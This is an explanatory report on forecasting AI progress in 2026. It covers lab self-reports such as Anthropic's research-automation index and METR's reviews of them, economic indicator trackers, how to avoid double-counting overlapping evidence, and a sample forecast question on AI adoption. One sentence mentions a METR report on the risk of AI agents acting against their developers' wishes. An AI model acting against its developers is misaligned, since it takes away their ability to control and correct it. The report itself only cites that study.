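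The rounding mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A company that has promised to act at a threshold has a reason to report a number just below it. That does not show that Anthropic did so deliberately, and Anthropic gave METR the private version.

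Reviews can also catch simpler errors. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* contained no remaining objections to how Anthropic presented its evidence, but still recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options.

Laboratories do not always redact heavily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The companies may have had fewer commercial secrets to protect because the report concerned the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes.

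### Exclude or discount

One reason to exclude self-reports is that companies can benefit from showing fast progress. Anthropic published its index two months before it sold shares to the public, when evidence of fast progress could attract investors. Companies also choose their own definitions and can change them, and exaggerating a research index has carried little penalty. That penalty has probably risen for Anthropic since its shares began trading, but not for OpenAI. A strict rule also prevents forecasters from seeing a number and then choosing a discount that supports what they already believed.

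The argument for including the laboratories' data is that no public record can replace it. A report that excludes it treats the acceleration of AI research as if nobody had measured it, and METR's review suggests that this would have been a mistake in 2026. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before it saw the data.

Some self-reports also run against the company's interest, which makes them more credible. Anthropic disclosed that safety work received only about 6% of its AI research compute in a sample week in July, an awkward figure for a company that stresses safety. Even this figure needs checking, but the website Globaia reports that Anthropic dropped a planned outside check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached conclusions. It is also often unclear which result would serve a company's interest. Rapid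 automation may please investors and alarm regulators, and the one public report that METR could compare with its private version erred on the low side. Discounting a company's figure should therefore mean giving it less weight as evidence in either direction, rather than simply lowering it.

On balance, it is better to include these figures at a discount, provided the forecaster sets the discount before she sees them. She can apply the discount by raising the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1. The powers below are judgements, and the example assumes a report that would have a likelihood ratio of 3 if she trusted it fully.

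| State of the self-report | Power | Discounted ratio | A 30% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear definition | 0 | 1 | 30% |
| Published definition and method, no outside check | 1/3 | 1.4 | 38% |
| Outside reviewer saw the data, but the company redacted key evidence | 2/3 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Audited against the definition, or reproduced | 1 | 3 | 56% |

The second row is stricter than the square root suggested for an unconfirmed benchmark score, because outsiders can often rerun a benchmark but can't re-rate Anthropic's tasks. The 26% figure belongs in the second row, and METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration belongs in the third. Both describe the same research at the same company, so multiplying their ratios would wrongly treat them as independent.

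For each figure, she should record the exact definition, the period, who did the rating and what the percentage is a share of. If any of these changes, she should start a new series, as with the Census Bureau's reworded question on AI use. She should also set a deadline for outside confirmation, longer than the one for benchmark scores, perhaps a year.

Anthropic may soon give her reason to revise the weights. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. If the evaluators re-rate a random sample of tasks and publish the result, she can give the index full weight. If they are allowed to publish only their conclusions, the index should move no further than the third row.

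## Combining the sources in one forecast

After weighing each source, a forecaster has to combine them without counting the same event twice. Two public systems from mid-2026 are useful starting points. Economists at the Federal Reserve listed indicators in the order they would expect them to move. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a research group led by Erik Brynjolfsson, set statistical thresholds for 12 economic series.

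### The Federal Reserve's sequence

Soto and colleagues divide their indicators into three stages: capability and cost, investment and adoption, and productivity and labour. The first stage includes METR's time horizons and also prices, because a capable system will not spread if it costs more than the staff it would help. Chips now do much more work per dollar, but memory has become a constraint. Soto and colleagues track memory prices through South Korean export data, because the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard type of memory chip. The team publishes no series for what firms pay to use AI, because list prices may differ from the prices in business contracts.

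For the second stage they use the Census Bureau's survey of AI use and data on capital expenditure, data-centre construction, computer equipment and chip production. For the third they compare productivity across industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI, compare unemployment across age groups, and look at layoffs and vacancies in the information industry.

Soto and colleagues described a buildout phase because, in July 2026, the indicators in the first two stages were rising quickly and those in the third had barely moved. They named three signs that could mark the end of that phase: a widening productivity gap between industries, a sustained change in employment among exposed workers, and productivity gains that accompany capital spending.

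The sequence does not include a size or date for any of these changes, so a forecaster who adopts it should write down her own thresholds and dates before the data arrive.

### Stanford's 12 series

The Stanford lab did set thresholds. Its tracker builds on a 2021 paper in which the economist William Nordhaus asked whether advances in computing would push economic growth past a point after which it would keep accelerating. He called this an economic singularity, proposed six tests for it, and concluded that it was not near.

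Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of his tests: faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for owners of capital, and a rising share of information technology in the capital stock. It leaves out how easily capital can replace labour and how much productivity growth the national accounts miss, because both are hard to measure regularly. It also leaves out the ratio of capital to output because the expected direction is unclear. The ratio could rise at first if machines accumulate before they raise output much, then fall as each machine produces more. The paper adds series on output, interest rates, energy, and capital's share of income along supply chains.

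For each series, the lab fits a straight-line trend to data from about 1997 to 2019, allowing for the tendency of high readings to follow one another. It uses the fitted model to simulate many possible values for the years after 2019, then compares the latest one-year average with them. An average at or above the 80th percentile of the simulated values counts as mild evidence of an economic transformation, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong evidence. An average at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against one, and anything else is neutral.

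Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) launched in June 2026 with two series showing strong evidence, three mild and seven neutral. By the 1 July update, the latest available, real interest rates had moved from neutral to mild, leaving two strong, four mild and six neutral. The lab described interest rates in the same words both times, so they had probably only just crossed the 80th percentile.

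Some of these readings could be due to chance. If nothing had changed, each series would still have a 20% chance of reaching mild or above, so on average 2.4 of the 12 would do so. If the series were also independent, the chance of at least five doing so would be about 7%, and of at least six about 2%, which would make the July count fairly good evidence of a change. But sorting the series by subject shows that they overlap.

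| Group | Series | Reading on 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Output; labour productivity; total factor productivity (output growth not explained by extra labour or capital) | 3 neutral |
| Capital's share of income | Whole economy; electronics supply chain; the supply chain with the highest share | 1 strong, 2 neutral |
| Information capital | Computing and communications equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; software and R&D as a share of all business assets | 1 strong, 2 mild |
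| Energy | Primary energy use; electricity generation | 1 mild, 1 neutral |
| Interest rates | Ten-year rate after inflation | 1 mild |

A jump in output raises all three growth series, because both productivity measures are calculated from output. The three series on information capital supply half of the six positive readings, and two of them include software. This overlap does not change the average of 2.4, but it makes very high and very low counts of positive readings more common. If the series in each group always moved together and the groups were independent, the chance of at least six positive readings would be about 12% instead of 2%. The real figure is probably in between, because the series in a group do not always agree.

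The two strong readings also need care, because a series can reach the 95th percentile by continuing an old trend. The lab centres its simulations on the trend's level in 2010 and does not extend the trend beyond that year. Suppose a share has risen by 0.2 percentage points a year since 2010 and normally varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. By 2026 it is 3.2 points above its 2010 level, while the 95th percentile is only about 2.5 points above, so the share counts as strong evidence even though its growth never sped up.

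The lab chose this rule because it wanted a series that had been falling to recover lost ground before it counted, and because it regards the persistence of a trend as evidence in its own right. This is reasonable if the rival forecast is that capital's share of income will settle near its 2010 level. But many sceptics expect the old trend to continue without any transformation, and the likelihood ratio against that forecast is close to 1. Both strong readings, for capital's share of income and for software and R&D, are continuations of upward trends that began long before generative AI arrived, so they provide little evidence about it.

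The neutral growth series are more informative because a transformation would eventually have to show up in them. The lab itself saw no decisive evidence of one.

The tracker's target has also changed. At launch the Stanford Digital Economy Lab called it the Takeoff Tracker and defined the target as explosive economic growth driven by AI. By July the lab had renamed it the Transformation Tracker and redefined the target as a change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution in a far shorter time. The statistical rules stayed the same, but anyone who wrote a forecast question about "takeoff" in June would have needed a saved copy of the original definition to resolve it.

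### One data centre, several records

Overlap is an even bigger problem when a forecaster combines different kinds of source. A single data centre can appear in a company's capex, in a request to the grid operator and in the Census Bureau's construction figures. Suppose the capex filing and the grid request each have a likelihood ratio of 1.6 for fast AI progress. Multiplying them gives 2.56, which would raise a 30% forecast to 52%.

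Multiplying the two ratios to get 2.56 is wrong if both records come from the same project. Say a company has an 80% chance of building the site if progress will be fast and a 50% chance if it will be slow, and both records appear if and only if it builds. The probability of seeing both records is then 80% or 50%, the same as for one record, so the ratio is still 1.6 and the forecast should rise only to 41%. Multiplying would be right only if the two records came from unrelated decisions.

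The same boom also appears in national statistics. Almost all AI chips installed in the United States are imported. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that imports of large computers, the customs category that includes most of these chips, rose in a year from an annual rate of $200 billion to over $500 billion. The same server can therefore count towards capex, imports and business investment in equipment, and later towards Stanford's series on computing equipment and electricity. Adding the Stanford readings to the Federal Reserve's investment indicators would count part of the boom twice.

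A simple way to avoid this is to group signals by cause:

1. For each signal, write down the event that would have produced it.
2. Put signals of the same event in one group.
3. Give each group a single likelihood ratio, normally that of its most reliable record.
4. Multiply the ratios of the groups, not of the individual signals.

The table applies this to nine signals, starting from a 30% probability of fast progress. The ratios are illustrative.

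| Cause | Signals | Every signal counted | One ratio per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies are building data centres | Capex, grid requests, construction, computer imports, electricity generation | 1.6⁵ = 10.5 | 1.6 |
| Models are becoming more capable | Epoch AI's index, METR's time horizon | 2² = 4 | 2 |
| Total employment is barely changing | Payrolls, unemployment rate | 0.74² = 0.55 | 0.74 |
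| Combined ratio | | 23 | 2.4 |
| Forecast of fast progress | | 91% | 50% |

Counting every signal separately raises an even chance to near certainty, mostly because it treats five records of the same building boom as independent evidence. A new state law on advanced AI would normally belong in the second group.

The groups are not perfectly independent either, because new data centres help to produce more capable models. If the forecaster thought this link was close enough to count the first two groups as one, she would keep only the ratio of 2, and her forecast would be 39%. She can also leave out each group in turn to see which matters most. Without the employment group the forecast would be 58%, and without the capability group 34%. A range from the mid-thirties to the high fifties reflects her uncertainty better than exactly 50%.

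Overlapping records are still worth collecting. If a filing, a permit and a satellite image agree, the forecaster can be more confident that the site exists, although the site is no stronger as evidence of AI progress. Disagreements can also be informative. Soto and colleagues suggest that rising capex alongside flat construction might be an early sign of supply constraints, or of a shift in spending towards software and running costs.

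### Matching sources to targets

Daly (2026), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, argued in *The AI Moment?* that because transformations take time, the Federal Reserve has to look for early indicators in the data and in business. But the indicators with the longest lead concern compute, while the Federal Reserve is mainly responsible for employment and inflation. The lead times below are approximate.

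| Source | Forecast target | Lead time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases that have not begun | Compute | Often two to three years | Sites can open late or change users |
| Grid connection requests | Compute | Several years, if the site is built | Many are duplicates or speculative |
| Satellite images of construction | Compute | About one to three and a half years | Buildings look the same whatever the chips are doing |
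| Cash capex | Compute | Months for servers, longer for buildings | Includes spending unrelated to AI |
| Laboratories' reports on their own research | Capability | Probably months before a model's release | Companies choose the definitions |
| Reproduced benchmark results | Capability on well-defined tasks | None | Real work is less tidy |
| Census survey of AI use | Use | None; may lead productivity by years | Light and heavy users count the same |
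| Hiring of young workers in exposed occupations | Effect on jobs | May fall well before total employment | Remote work and weak demand have similar effects |
| Payroll totals and productivity | Economic effect | None, and revisions can take a year or more | Many other causes |
| Disclosure laws | New evidence on capability and safety | Months to over three years before the first reports | Legislators can delay or repeal duties |

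Construction that is already visible is useful for a forecast about the end of 2027, but a grid request filed today will hardly affect that forecast. A forecast about jobs in 2030 can use all of these sources, though each extra step between the source and employment makes the inference less certain.

### A forecast question for 2028

A forecast is easiest to check when someone else can settle it without asking the forecaster what she meant. The example below is about AI use, because use links capability to economic effect and a regular official survey measures it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, and the same survey gave 22% in July 2026.

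| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Will at least 30% of US firms report that they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks? |
| Series | The national estimate from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, averaged over all survey periods that end between 1 April and 30 June 2028 |
| Vintage | The figures on the bureau's website on 31 July 2028, saved that day; later revisions do not count |
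| Threshold | An average of 30.0% or more before rounding |
| Fallback if the wording changes | If the bureau publishes results for both wordings over the same weeks, convert the new figures with the ratio between them; otherwise cancel the question |
| Fallback if the survey ends | If at least six estimates for 2028 exist, average the last six; otherwise cancel the question |
| Forecast in December 2026 | 69% yes |
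| Result that counts against the forecaster | An average below 30% |

At the recent pace of about half a percentage point a month, the rate would reach roughly 33% by the middle of that quarter. To reach the 30% threshold, adoption would need to keep growing at about 70% of that pace.

The forecaster gets to 69% by averaging over two hypotheses, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. She thinks there is a 70% chance that adoption will keep spreading at roughly its recent pace, in which case she puts the chance of a yes at 90%. If adoption levels off early instead, she puts the chance of a yes at 20%. The forecast is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

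The main evidence that AI adoption may plateau early comes from Ramp, a payments company. Understanding AI reports that 45% of a sample of 85,000 Ramp customers pay for Anthropic's services, but that this share has hardly grown since July 2026, and that OpenAI's has been flat since mid-2025. Ramp's customers are not representative of US firms, and their adoption rate is already much higher than the national rate, so it could level off first.

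If the average is below 30%, the forecaster's belief in continued spread should fall from 70% to about 23%. If it is 30% or above, her belief should rise to about 91%. She can score the forecast by squaring the gap between her probability and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. She would score 0.10 on a yes and 0.48 on a no, while someone who said 50% would score 0.25 either way. Scores from twenty questions like this would start to show whether she is a good forecaster, which one score can't do.

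The fallback is there because the bureau has already reworded the survey once, as Gowder mentions in a summary of Allen's note. If the bureau went back to the old wording, a true 30% would appear as about 17%, and the question would wrongly resolve as no. Allen also used two other surveys, one of individuals and one of business executives, but neither is a good substitute because the share of people who use AI is a different quantity from the share of firms that do.

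The question also measures only how many firms use AI, not how much they use it. According to Understanding AI, customers who paid Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025 spent about ten times as much in total a year later. Usage could therefore grow a lot while the Census figure stayed at 25%. That growth would not make the forecaster's answer correct, but the possibility is a good reason to write a second question about spending by existing customers.

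### When benchmarks and labour data disagree

In 2026 benchmark scores rose quickly while total employment and unemployment changed little. In *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?*, McCrory (2026), head of economics at Anthropic, found this puzzling because he thought the growth in AI's output and its spread among firms should already have had some effect on jobs. Part of his explanation is that there is no job in which AI systematically handles every task, so most workers still have something to do that it can't.

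Economists who expect a lag think firms must reorganise before the gains appear. Carollo and colleagues think productivity growth may rise further over the next several years as workers and firms learn to use AI better. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas first wrote that gains found in studies of individual tasks had not reached the aggregate statistics. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the official data, he concluded that they were starting to. Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June, thought the pickup mostly had earlier causes, and in July the Stanford lab found no break in labour productivity growth. Economists can therefore draw different conclusions from official data, depending on which release they use and how they test it.

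Others expect slow diffusion, with AI taking a long time to spread into everyday work however capable it becomes. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that the technology would advance very fast but enter the economy more slowly than people think. Rinehart (2026) made a similar case to a US Senate committee, pointing to uneven adoption and the other investments firms need to make before they benefit.

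Surveys of use support the slow-diffusion view for now. Common Dreams' *A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario* cites OECD figures that 60% to 75% of adults in most of the countries covered use generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10% use it for work every day. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed US executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and also found that adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives reported gains mainly from innovation and higher demand, not from cutting costs. Employment could therefore stay flat even at firms where AI works well, because a firm that uses AI to win customers has little reason to dismiss staff.

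The eventual effect may also be small. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) cites a 2024 article in which the economist Daron Acemoglu found it difficult to derive very large economic gains from the tasks AI was then meant to perform. Models have improved greatly since, which weakens his argument but does not refute it.

Flat labour data in 2026 fit all three views, so they can't show which is right, but the views differ on what should happen next. If the lag view is correct, heavy users should be reorganising their work now, and productivity should pick up first in the most exposed industries. If diffusion is slow, the share of people who use AI daily at work should stay low for years. If the effect is small, daily use could become common without much change in productivity.

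*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes widely different possible outcomes for 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment, which would be very hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, GDP grows by 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Flat labour data in 2028 would hardly count against the modest scenario, but would count heavily against the extreme one, because nearly all of the change would have to happen in two years.

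Until then, a forecaster should not average benchmarks and labour data into one figure for "AI progress". In 2026 she could reasonably predict both rapid gains on well-defined tasks and little change in total employment over the next year.

People acting on such forecasts can compare the cost of preparing with the cost of being unprepared. Suppose a state could spend $2 million now to design a retraining programme that would save $40 million if many workers lost their jobs by 2030. The design is worth paying for if the probability of those losses is above 5%, so an official who estimates 10% and one who estimates 40% should both fund it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a call for this kind of early preparation, signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers. Its supporters included Acemoglu, who had earlier doubted that AI would bring large gains,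 and Brynjolfsson, who expects much more from it.

The same reasoning favours caution when a commitment is expensive and hard to reverse. A company that signs a 20-year data-centre lease is betting that customers will pay for AI, which benchmark scores alone can't establish. Common Dreams describes an OECD scenario in which disappointing AI returns cause a market crash that, combined with high energy prices, lowers global growth by about 0.7 percentage points in 2027. The OECD's chief economist said this was not a prediction for the coming year. But a company or lender that could not survive such a crash should want evidence both that models are improving and that customers are paying for them before it commits.
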